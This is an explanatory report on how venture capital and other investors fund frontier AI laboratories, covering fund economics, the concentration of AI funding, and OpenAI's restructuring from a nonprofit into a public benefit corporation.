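# Venture capital and commercial incentives in frontier AI development

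## How venture capital works and who else pays for frontier AI

Frontier laboratories are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, raise money from outside investors, and in recent years they have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time. Google and Meta pay for similar work largely with profits from their older businesses, mainly advertising. Much of the money goes to compute, the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run the models.

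Frontier AI laboratories get money from funders who want different things in return. A pension fund wants a return on its investment, a chip maker may want a customer, and a bank wants its loan repaid with interest. These aims can affect which products a laboratory builds, how soon it releases them and how much it spends on safety, though how strongly is disputed. Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, hoping that a few of those companies will grow enormously. American venture deals totaled $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies received 82.7 percent of that, according to the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026).

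### Inside a venture fund

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. It raises a fund from limited partners, institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, which each promise a fixed sum. The firm's partners manage the fund and call in the money as they find companies to back, usually over the first three to five years. A fund lasts about ten years, and the partners spend the remaining years supporting those companies and turning the shares into cash.

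A venture fund's managers typically collect an annual fee of 2 percent of the money investors have promised, plus a fifth of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year, however the investments perform. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) points out that carried interest gives managers a share of the profits but not the losses.

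Start-ups receive venture capital in rounds. A seed round pays for a prototype, Series A for a first expansion, and Series B and later rounds for larger-scale growth. Each round usually covers twelve to twenty-four months of spending. If existing investors, who know the company well, refuse to fund the next round, their refusal tends to deter others, so founders have good reason to meet the targets they agreed to.

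Each funding round puts a price on the whole company, called its valuation. If a fund pays $5 million for a tenth of a start-up, the valuation is $50 million after the investment and $45 million before it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the investment and $965 billion after, so at the headline price the investors bought a little under 7 percent of the company. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly survey by NVCA and the data firm PitchBook, cautions that investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. It also notes that the headline valuation in such rounds is usually the highest price that any investor paid, though not all of them paid that much.

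Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If a fund pays $5 million for a tenth of a start-up that later sells for $8 million, the fund collects its $5 million first and everyone else divides the remaining $3 million. If the start-up sells for $500 million, the fund converts its holding to ordinary shares and takes its tenth, $50 million. A less common type, participating preferred shares, gives the investor both the refund and the tenth. Founders therefore receive little or nothing from a disappointing sale but a great deal from a very large one.

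The firm that leads a round usually gets a board seat, and investors often negotiate vetoes, for instance over a sale below a certain price. They usually get their money back only at the exit, when another company buys the start-up or the start-up sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The median time from a company's first venture round to its IPO reached a record 7.85 years in 2025, which is most of a fund's life (NVCA, 2026). Investors can sometimes sell earlier to other private buyers, and such sales now rival IPOs in value.

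### Twenty investments and one winner

Suppose, leaving aside the annual fee, that a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty start-ups. Twelve fail and return nothing. Four return half the investment, for a total of $10 million, and three return three times the investment, for a total of $45 million. The fund bought a tenth of the last company, but later funding rounds diluted its holding to a twentieth. That company sells for $5 billion, so the fund receives $250 million.

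The fund has turned $100 million into $305 million. The managers take $41 million, a fifth of the $205 million profit, and the limited partners receive $264 million. The other nineteen companies returned only $55 million of the $95 million invested in them, so without the winner the managers would have earned no carried interest.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real venture returns follow a similar pattern. About 80 percent of venture investments return no more than the original stake, and fewer than 5 percent return at least twenty times the stake, according to Stanford (2025) in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, an analysis for PitchBook. Broughman and Wansley cite figures from one large limited partner in which about 6 percent of investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. In the same data, the most successful funds had more losing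 investments than other funds. Broughman and Wansley quote Scott Kupor of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund."

Now let each of the twenty founders choose between a cautious plan and a bold one. The cautious plan doubles the fund's $5 million for certain. The bold plan has a 5 percent chance of returning sixty times the stake, $300 million, and otherwise returns nothing. On average the bold plan is worth $15 million and the cautious one $10 million. A third plan is bolder still, with the same prize but only a 3 percent chance of winning it, which makes it worth $9 million on average, less than playing safe. If all twenty companies follow the same plan and their fortunes are independent, the fund's prospects look like this:

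| Plan for all twenty companies | Average total returned | Managers' average carried interest | Limited partners' average share | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain doubling | $200m | $20m | $180m | 0% |
| 5% chance of sixty times the stake | $300m | $47m | $253m | 36% |
| 3% chance of sixty times the stake | $180m | $27m | $153m | 54% |

The second row shows why venture investors like long shots. Both managers and limited partners do better on average than with the certain doubling, and a pension fund that holds shares in many venture funds, along with other investments, can tolerate a 36 percent chance that one of them ends up worthless. The third row is more troubling because the gamble destroys value on average and leaves the limited partners worse off, yet the managers still expect to earn more than they would from the safe choice. They keep a fifth of any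 win and pay for none of the losses. The main restraint on them is reputation, since a firm that loses an entire fund will struggle to raise another.

Common shareholders of Good Technology Corporation sued, alleging that venture investors on its board had refused an IPO because the price was too low for them to collect carried interest. The company kept looking for a better exit but did not find one.

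The table's figures also hold only if the start-ups succeed or fail independently. Twenty AI start-ups that all rely on the same few models and on investor demand for AI shares could fail together, in which case backing all twenty would offer much less protection than it seems to.

Founders see these gambles differently from their investors because a founder has only one company, and often most of their wealth is in it. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors therefore strike an unwritten bargain with founders. The founder pursues a high-risk strategy, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when things go badly and find a soft landing if the company fails. Their examples of such strategies include hiring people without vetting them, releasing unfinished products, neglecting legal compliance, and selling something illegal in the hope that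 its popularity will change the law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025) similarly links skewed returns to an emphasis on rapid growth.

An older view holds nearly the opposite, that venture investors sit on boards to keep founders in check. That view is partly right, but the practice has weakened. Investors controlled 37.3 percent of start-up boards after the Series A round in 2002 and 10.1 percent in 2017. Competition among investors for the most sought-after founders could explain much of that decline without any unwritten bargain, and Broughman and Wansley accept that it contributed. The figures also don't establish whether companies with permissive boards do more damage.

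### Losses that fall on other people

Investors in a company have limited liability. If the company cannot pay what it owes, including compensation to people it has injured, its creditors ordinarily cannot pursue the shareholders for the rest. Investors can therefore lose no more than they invested, even if the company does far more damage than that to other people. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

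Suppose the bold plan, with its 5 percent chance of success, also carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to outsiders, whether or not the business succeeds. The expected damage is $500 million. The accident would also wipe out the fund's stake, so the plan's expected value to the fund falls by 1 percent, from $15 million to $14.85 million. The cautious plan is still worth only $10 million, so managers who consider only the fund's return will choose the bold plan. They will count the accident risk as a loss of $150,000 rather than $500 million.

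The expected damage from the bold plan exceeds even the combined gain to all shareholders. If the fund owns a twentieth of the company at the exit, the company is worth roughly $100 million more on average under the bold plan than under the cautious one, which is a fifth of the expected damage. Outsiders may also gain from a new technology, and a full account would include those gains.

A good reply to this argument is that investors can also lose money when their company causes harm. Injured people sue, customers leave, and regulators impose fines or stop sales, and any of these can cut the value of a stake long before the company is bankrupt. An investor whose $5 million has grown to $300 million on paper has $300 million to lose. The gap between private and public loss is therefore widest when a company is small relative to the damage it could do. A laboratory worth close to a trillion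 dollars could, in principle, pay a $50 billion claim, although its valuation is not cash and would fall sharply after such an accident.

These pressures are weak when victims cannot trace an injury to one company, when the law gives them no claim, or when the damage appears after the early investors have sold. They also depend on investors paying attention. The venture firms that backed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, including Sequoia, had their own money at risk but took no board seats, and they did not know that the company was stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

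Company law offers a partial remedy in the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted this form. It gives directors legal protection if they turn down a profitable but harmful plan, but it does not require them to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Investors in a PBC have the same limited liability as investors in any other company.

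### What venture capital finances well and badly

Fewer than one in four hundred new American businesses receive venture capital, yet venture-backed companies made up 47 percent of IPOs between 1995 and 2018, a figure that Broughman and Wansley take from the economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda. Amazon, Apple and Google all had venture backing. Venture capital suits fields like software, where a small team can test an idea cheaply within a year or two, because investors can drop the failures early and put more money into the few that work.

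In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Nanda worry that only a narrow band of technologies meets venture investors' requirements, that a small number of investors decide where much of the money goes, and that those investors have become lax about governance. Work that takes fifteen years to show a result fits badly into a ten-year fund, as does work whose benefits the company cannot sell, which includes much basic science and some safety research.

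Frontier AI fits the venture capital model awkwardly. Its foundations came from decades of government-funded research, and venture capital sped up what followed, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Training a frontier model is also expensive, whereas a start-up that builds on somebody else's model can be as cheap to test as any other software company. Anthropic's funding round in the spring of 2026 was almost as large as the $67 billion that American venture funds raised from their limited partners in all of 2025.

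### The other payers

The label "venture" on a very large round is misleading. NVCA estimates that between a quarter and a third of the money invested in American venture-backed companies in 2025 was not formally venture capital. It puts the amount at no less than $80 billion and probably above $100 billion. This money came from corporations, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and endowments that invested directly. Deals that included such investors made up $379.4 billion of the $412.7 billion total for the first half of 2026. That figure includes the venture firms' share of each deal, so it does not measure how much the other investors paid.

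Their share matters most in the largest deals. Four deals accounted for 31 percent of American venture investment in the first nine months of 2025, and Stanford reports that much of the capital in them came from large technology companies. Some venture firms have grown in response. Lightspeed Venture Partners raised $9 billion in new funds in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz was preparing a $10 billion fund. Even these sums would cover only a fraction of the largest rounds.

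Late investors also face different odds from the fund with twenty start-ups. An investor who paid the headline price in Anthropic's $65 billion round could make sixty times the stake only if the company became worth about $58 trillion. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that outcomes in late rounds cluster around the middle, while early deals carry both more risk and more upside. Long shots therefore appeal mainly to early investors. Late investors face a different pressure, because only continued rapid growth can justify the price they paid.

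**Strategic investors** are companies that buy a stake partly to gain a customer, a supplier or a technology. They may accept a mediocre return on the shares if the investment helps their main business. For example, a cloud company may back a laboratory that then rents its data centres. Corporate investors took part in 21.1 percent of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals accounted for 82.6 percent of the money invested.

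**Sovereign wealth funds** invest the savings of a state. They have no ten-year deadline, and besides a financial return they may want jobs, access to technology or influence in an industry that their governments consider important. Their priorities surely differ from fund to fund, and outsiders can rarely tell what they are.

Crossover investors are hedge funds and asset managers that buy both private and listed shares. They mostly hope to buy before an IPO and profit when the shares trade at a higher price on the public market. They took part in deals worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, while the number of their deals fell to the lowest level since 2019.

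**Lenders** have almost the opposite interests to venture investors. A bank that lends $5 million receives the same interest whether the borrower becomes worth $50 million or $5 billion, so it gains nothing extra if a bold plan succeeds and may lose the whole loan if it fails. It looks for steady revenue and assets it can seize. Interest is due whether or not a product is ready, so a heavily indebted laboratory has to find income soon. Venture-backed American companies borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026 through just 280 loans, including a $20 billion refinancing for SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought the frontier laboratory xAI earlier in the year.

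SpaceX then turned to **public shareholders**, raising $75 billion in the largest IPO up to that time. Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, so they don't need an exit. They see regular financial reports and react to them, which gives managers a reason to care about the next quarter's revenue. But they may have little say in how the company is run. In recent years, about 30 percent of venture-backed companies going public have given some holders, usually the founders, extra votes per share.

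Finally, some companies pay for AI out of **their own profits**. Google can train a model without a funding round, a new valuation or a prospective exit, and its managers can wait longer for a return than a venture fund could. Companies like this also have an existing business to defend, and may build AI products chiefly to keep people using a search engine or a social network. Venture statistics exclude this spending. An experimental estimate cited by the OECD puts AI-related investment within the European Union, by companies and governments combined, at up to €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times worldwide venture investment in AI companies that year.

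## How concentrated the money is by company, country and city

Most of the venture money for AI goes into a small number of very large deals. In 2025 AI companies worldwide raised $258.7 billion, 61 percent of all venture investment, according to the OECD. Deals above $100 million made up 73 percent of that money, and the five largest came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter. The median deal was $5 million, but a few very large rounds raised the average to $35.8 million.

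### A handful of companies

Funding was even more concentrated in the first quarter of 2026, when five companies raised $195.6 billion of the $267.2 billion that went to American companies, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026). The five were the frontier laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the self-driving car company Waymo, and the data software company Databricks. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. Roughly 4,600 other deals made up the remaining $71.6 billion.

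OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43 percent of venture funding worldwide, according to Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). If Crunchbase counted OpenAI's round at $122 billion, subtracting that and the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the spring leaves about $30 billion for Anthropic's first-quarter round. By the same arithmetic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks together raised about $44 billion.

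The two laboratories raised 53 percent of the $412.7 billion in American funding that PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) reports for the first half of the year, and about 56 percent of the American total that Crunchbase's figures imply.

Neither laboratory announced another round on that scale in the third quarter, and the totals dropped. Worldwide funding was $159 billion, 64 percent of which went to AI companies, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which also draws on Crunchbase. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but they took only about a third of the money, down from the 53 percent that 16 such companies took in the second quarter. This measure of concentration therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI or Anthropic is raising money.

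### Why the totals disagree

Crunchbase's totals are lower than those of the accounting firm KPMG, which published figures for the first two quarters in *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) and has since added an estimate for the third. The American column below comes from PitchBook-NVCA, and its second-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the first quarter.

| 2026 | Crunchbase, worldwide | KPMG, worldwide | PitchBook-NVCA, United States |
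|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $305bn | $332.9bn | $267.2bn |
| Second quarter | $205bn | $227.4bn | $145.5bn |
| Third quarter | $159bn | $170.9bn | $98.4bn |

Estimates of worldwide venture investment for 2025 are further apart. The OECD puts the total at $427.1 billion and Crunchbase at $440 billion. PitchBook's figure was $512 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported in *PitchBook* (2026).

Estimates differ partly because sources define venture capital differently. The OECD uses data from Preqin, a British firm that defines it as money for new or growing businesses with long-term growth potential. PitchBook counts any purchase of shares in a start-up by an outsider, including individuals and large corporations. It also includes deals that mix shares with debt, but not deals that are only debt. Crunchbase's European total for the third quarter of 2026 includes $3.36 billion that the British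 data centre company Nscale raised through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

Databases also record different values and dates for the same deal. Many of the largest rounds arrive in instalments or include money promised earlier, as Anthropic's $65 billion round did. PitchBook-NVCA records OpenAI's first-quarter round at $122 billion, but *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026), reporting Crunchbase data, gives $110 billion. Researchers also keep adding deals after a quarter has ended. In July, Crunchbase put funding for the second quarter of 2026 at $205 billion, but the 25 percent fall it reported for the third quarter implies a second-quarter total of about $212 billion.

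The definition of an AI company probably matters most for shares of investment. The OECD combines Preqin's categories with an automated keyword search of company descriptions, so how a firm describes itself can affect whether it is counted. Figures for narrower categories are even less reliable. The OECD puts investment in generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, at $35.3 billion in all of 2025. Struta (2025), writing for the data firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, counted $73.6 billion in the first nine months alone, including investment in OpenAI and Anthropic.

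The OECD puts the American share of AI funding in 2025 at about 75 percent, while Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital?* cites a figure of 85 percent for the first nine months from the data firm CB Insights. With estimates this far apart, a gap of a few percentage points between two databases means little. A large change within one database is better evidence, as long as its publisher hasn't changed the method.

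### Outside the United States

According to the OECD, American AI companies received $194 billion in 2025. Companies in the European Union received $15.8 billion, or 6 percent of the world total. Companies in China received $13.9 billion and those in the United Kingdom $13.8 billion, about 5 percent each. Three deals made up about half of the British figure, so one more or one fewer deal of that size could have changed the ranking below the United States.

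Some of the money that American companies raise comes from abroad. American investors supplied $124 billion of the 2025 total, and the OECD could not trace another $36 billion to any country. Even if all the untraced money came from American investors, and they invested only at home, foreigners would still have supplied $34 billion of what American companies received. British investors put $20.7 billion into AI companies around the world, one and a half times what British AI companies raised.

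European start-ups raised $25 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years, and three-quarters of it went to AI companies. North American funding fell 35 percent from the previous quarter but was still $92 billion.

Mistral, a frontier laboratory in Paris, closed the largest European deal of that quarter. It raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), which Dina describes as the largest venture round ever for a European company. OpenAI's first-quarter round was about 35 times as large. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion in 2025 in a round led by ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. ASML is an unusual strategic investor because it sells to chip manufacturers rather than to laboratories. Mistral therefore cannot simply spend ASML's money on ASML's products, as a laboratory can when its investor is a cloud company.

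A laboratory with this much less money can buy less compute and has to choose its projects more carefully. Mistral has let anyone download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of its models, and it also sells to businesses and governments that want to run models on their own machines. This approach suits a company short of capital because the customers pay for much of the hardware. The financial gap is clear, but its effect on Mistral's products is only a plausible inference, because the same approach would suit a richer company whose customers wanted a European supplier.

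The figures for China need more caution. Venture data leave out most government spending on AI and large companies' internal spending, both of which matter a great deal in China. No venture deal takes place when Alibaba or Huawei trains a model with its own revenue, or when a local government subsidises a data centre. The data may include a state fund's purchase of shares in a start-up, but they exclude grants and cheap electricity.

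Google and Meta leave the same gap in the American figures, so China's 5 percent of venture deals is a poor measure of its share of AI spending. That share is probably higher, but the OECD's data do not show by how much. Chinese laboratories have also begun to raise large sums from investors. Of the 16 companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, seven were frontier laboratories, and three of those were the Chinese firms DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot.

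### The San Francisco Bay Area

Most American venture money goes to the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Silicon Valley. Companies there raised $221.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $98.6 billion in the second, about 77 percent of American venture investment in all industries for the half-year. For AI alone, the Bay Area takes over 70 percent of North American venture funding, according to a review by the consultancy BCG cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Start-ups are more spread out, and in the second quarter the Bay Area had only about a fifth of the American deals that PitchBook-NVCA assigned to a location.

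OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, account for much of this concentration. Without the $217 billion they raised, the Bay Area's share for the half-year would be a little over 50 percent, close to its share for the whole of 2025. These figures are also based on where a company has its head office, but a San Francisco laboratory may spend much of its money on chips from Taiwan and data centres in Texas.

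The usual explanation for the clustering is the location of skilled people. According to PitchBook-NVCA, people who can build frontier models are scarce and concentrated on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area. Amy Wu Martin of the venture firm Menlo Ventures said in the survey that a concentration of research talent is often the deciding factor when investors consider a model developer. A researcher who leaves a Bay Area laboratory can start or join another without moving, and can hire former colleagues nearby.

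Earlier investors reinforce the geographic concentration. A venture partner who sits on several boards can more easily monitor companies within driving distance, and founders who have sold a company often invest in new ones nearby. But investors evidently can fund distant companies, since British funds put so much money into foreign ones.

Cloud suppliers and large pools of savings explain why the money is concentrated in the United States better than they explain why it is concentrated in one city. American laboratories can get both compute and investment from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in and around Seattle, where start-ups raised only $1.5 billion in the second quarter. Being close to pension funds and university endowments does not seem to matter much either. Start-ups in Boston, which has two of the country's richest universities, Harvard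 and MIT, raised $5.1 billion. Those in New York, the country's financial centre, raised $11.7 billion.

Investors pay more for shares when they expect an easy exit. The United States has a deep stock market and many companies that can afford large acquisitions. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old coding start-up in San Francisco, for $60 billion. In Europe, conditions for stock market listings remained subdued in the third quarter, according to KPMG. Successful exits also return cash to limited partners, who can put it into new venture funds. But even in the United States, exits are concentrated. Only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 private companies were each worth at least $1 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA.

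### Whether concentration narrows what companies build

Lerner and Nanda worry that if a few investors choose most of the winners, ideas that don't appeal to those investors may never be tried. Three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised 48.1 percent of the money raised by American venture funds in the first half of 2026. First-time funds, which might back different ideas, raised about 4.5 percent of the total through September.

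PitchBook-NVCA calls the current market an "era of consensus deals," in which investors crowd into the same companies. Nisha Dua, whose firm BBG Ventures backs early-stage start-ups, said in the survey that money in such periods flows through the same networks to the same types of founder. Dua has an interest in making this complaint, because BBG presents itself to limited partners as an alternative to firms that invest this way, but it is consistent with the fundraising figures.

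Defenders of this concentration reply that capital follows talent and that large models need large sums. The second point is hard to dispute, since no start-up could train a frontier model if investors divided the same money equally among thousands of them. But the need for large sums doesn't justify making so few large investments. The $217 billion that went to OpenAI and Anthropic would have paid for about sixty rounds the size of Mistral's latest, although sixty more laboratories might not have found enough good researchers or chips, and some would have copied one another.

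The claim about talent is harder to test because researchers attract capital, but capital also attracts researchers, who want high pay and enough compute for their experiments. Knowing where the money and the people are cannot show which came first.

The giant rounds seem to have added to smaller venture deals without replacing them, which gives some support to defenders of this concentration. American deals below $100 million fell from 43.8 percent of venture investment in 2024 to 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026, but their total value rose from about $94 billion in 2024 to $106 billion in 2025, and was $51 billion in the first six months of 2026.

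Funding for companies outside AI has a similar recent history. Subtracting PitchBook-NVCA's AI figures from its totals leaves about $99 billion in 2024, $110 billion in 2025 and $57 billion in the first half of 2026. The 2021 figure was $237 billion, but most of the fall had happened by 2023, before the largest AI rounds. This doesn't rule out the possibility that AI has drawn investment away from other fields. Their funding might have recovered by now without the enthusiasm for AI, and a database of completed deals omits companies that failed to raise money.

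Investors are still funding new companies. An estimated 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record. Worldwide, companies founded since 2022 received half of the capital invested in the third quarter. AI coding tools have made many of these companies cheaper to start.

However, the new companies' reliance on the same few models limits how much variety they add. A legal assistant and a tutoring service may compete in different markets while renting the same model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence so far suggests that concentrated funding has left plenty of room for different products. It more seriously limits how many organisations can train a frontier model in their own way, because doing so requires very large funding rounds that few companies get.

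## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company with shareholders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has since changed its legal form twice, in 2019 and 2025. Each time, it said that it needed a structure that could raise more capital, and investors gained a larger claim on its future profits.

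### From donations to a capped return

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) recounts that Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Musk gave about $38 million in its first years. Donors expected no financial return, so nobody could press OpenAI to sell anything.

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat an elite human player of a competitive video game. Ilya Sutskever, then the laboratory's chief scientist, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the victory persuaded the founders they would "need a big computer" to go further (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The founders discussed setting up a business to pay for it. Musk did not object, but he wanted control of the business and most of the economic interest. The others refused, and Musk left the board in early 2018. Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a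 for-profit arm with limited profits, as long as "the tail shouldn't wag the dog" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while serving its mission. The nonprofit controlled the new company. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

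Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1 percent of the company, at a valuation of $1 billion, and later rounds did not dilute the holding. The cap would have divided the value of that holding as follows:

| Value of the company | Value of the 1 percent holding | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $500m | $500m | nothing |
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | nothing |
| $500bn | $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |
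| $852bn | $8.52bn | $1bn | $7.52bn |

The cap therefore had no effect until a $10 million investment had grown to $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. Few venture investments get anywhere near that. Even the bold plan in the earlier venture fund example, which would return sixty times the stake if it succeeded, would have fallen well below the cap. First-round investors thus had nearly the usual reasons to want rapid growth. The cap mattered only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful, but OpenAI expected that succeeding at its mission would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff.

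By late 2023, the first investors had not reached the cap on their returns. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, a note for investors, valued Khosla Ventures' $50 million investment at $4.3 billion, or 86 times as much. That estimate assumes the stake grew in proportion to OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $1 billion to $86 billion. It ignores dilution, so the true multiple was probably lower.

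Later investors negotiated their own caps on returns, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment. A footnote showed a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. If that increase applied to Microsoft's cap, as seems likely, the cap would have risen every year.

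The 2019 contracts also required investors and employees to accept that the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These were strong formal protections, but OpenAI now depended on employees whose wealth rose with its valuation and on a few investors rich enough to pay for its computers.

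### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It did not need permission from any investor (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and none voted against. They relied partly on a report by Sutskever, one of the four, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Sutskever testified that he had considered such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Mira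 Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

In this testimony, the directors complained mainly that they could not oversee a chief executive whose word they did not trust, so their account doesn't describe a simple conflict between safety and profit. Safety was one reason they thought oversight mattered, and McCauley said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

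Staff and Microsoft had no legal power to reverse the vote, but they could leave the board in charge of a laboratory with no employees. California Insider reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company by 18 November. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would go. According to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026), Nadella acknowledged on the witness stand an offer to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

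Microsoft hardly needed to make a demand, because its job offer gave OpenAI's employees a safe way to leave together and made their threat to quit credible. Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever, who voted for his return, called the reversal "a Hail Mary" in testimony and said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Employees also had money at stake that month, because Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell said they now expected either no sale or a lower price, according to The Loadstar's account of the same report. After Altman returned, Heeter and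 Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale of up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, was back on track.

The sale gave many employees a personal reason to want Altman back quickly, but that does not prove it was decisive. They might also have feared for their jobs, disliked how the board handled the dismissal, or preferred Altman. All these motives would have led them to support his return, so it is impossible to tell from their behaviour which mattered most. The sale still shows how investors without a vote could influence events, because the value of employees' shares depended on what outsiders would pay.

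McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, left the board when Altman returned. Microsoft executives and Altman had discussed possible new directors by text message, and Nadella testified that he opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for this advice and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft also gained an observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified about a concern that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

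### SoftBank's condition

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was planning to replace its capped structure with one in which investors would hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On 31 March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI with co-investors, at a valuation of $260 billion before the investment. Much of the money depended on OpenAI's restructuring. According to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion would arrive in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some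 circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it did not.

An economic waterfall is the set of rules that determines who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it kept its old rules.

SoftBank's announcement is firm evidence that a major investor made funding conditional on the restructuring, but the evidence that other investors did so is weaker. OpenAI was planning to restructure before this deal, and news of its plans had already led Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, to open a review in October 2024. SoftBank added a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Its published condition concerned the division of profits, with no mention of the nonprofit's control.

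OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California because a charity cannot dispose of its assets as freely as a business can. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Each then agreed not to object to the revised plan, subject to conditions.

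The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Through special shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell the business.

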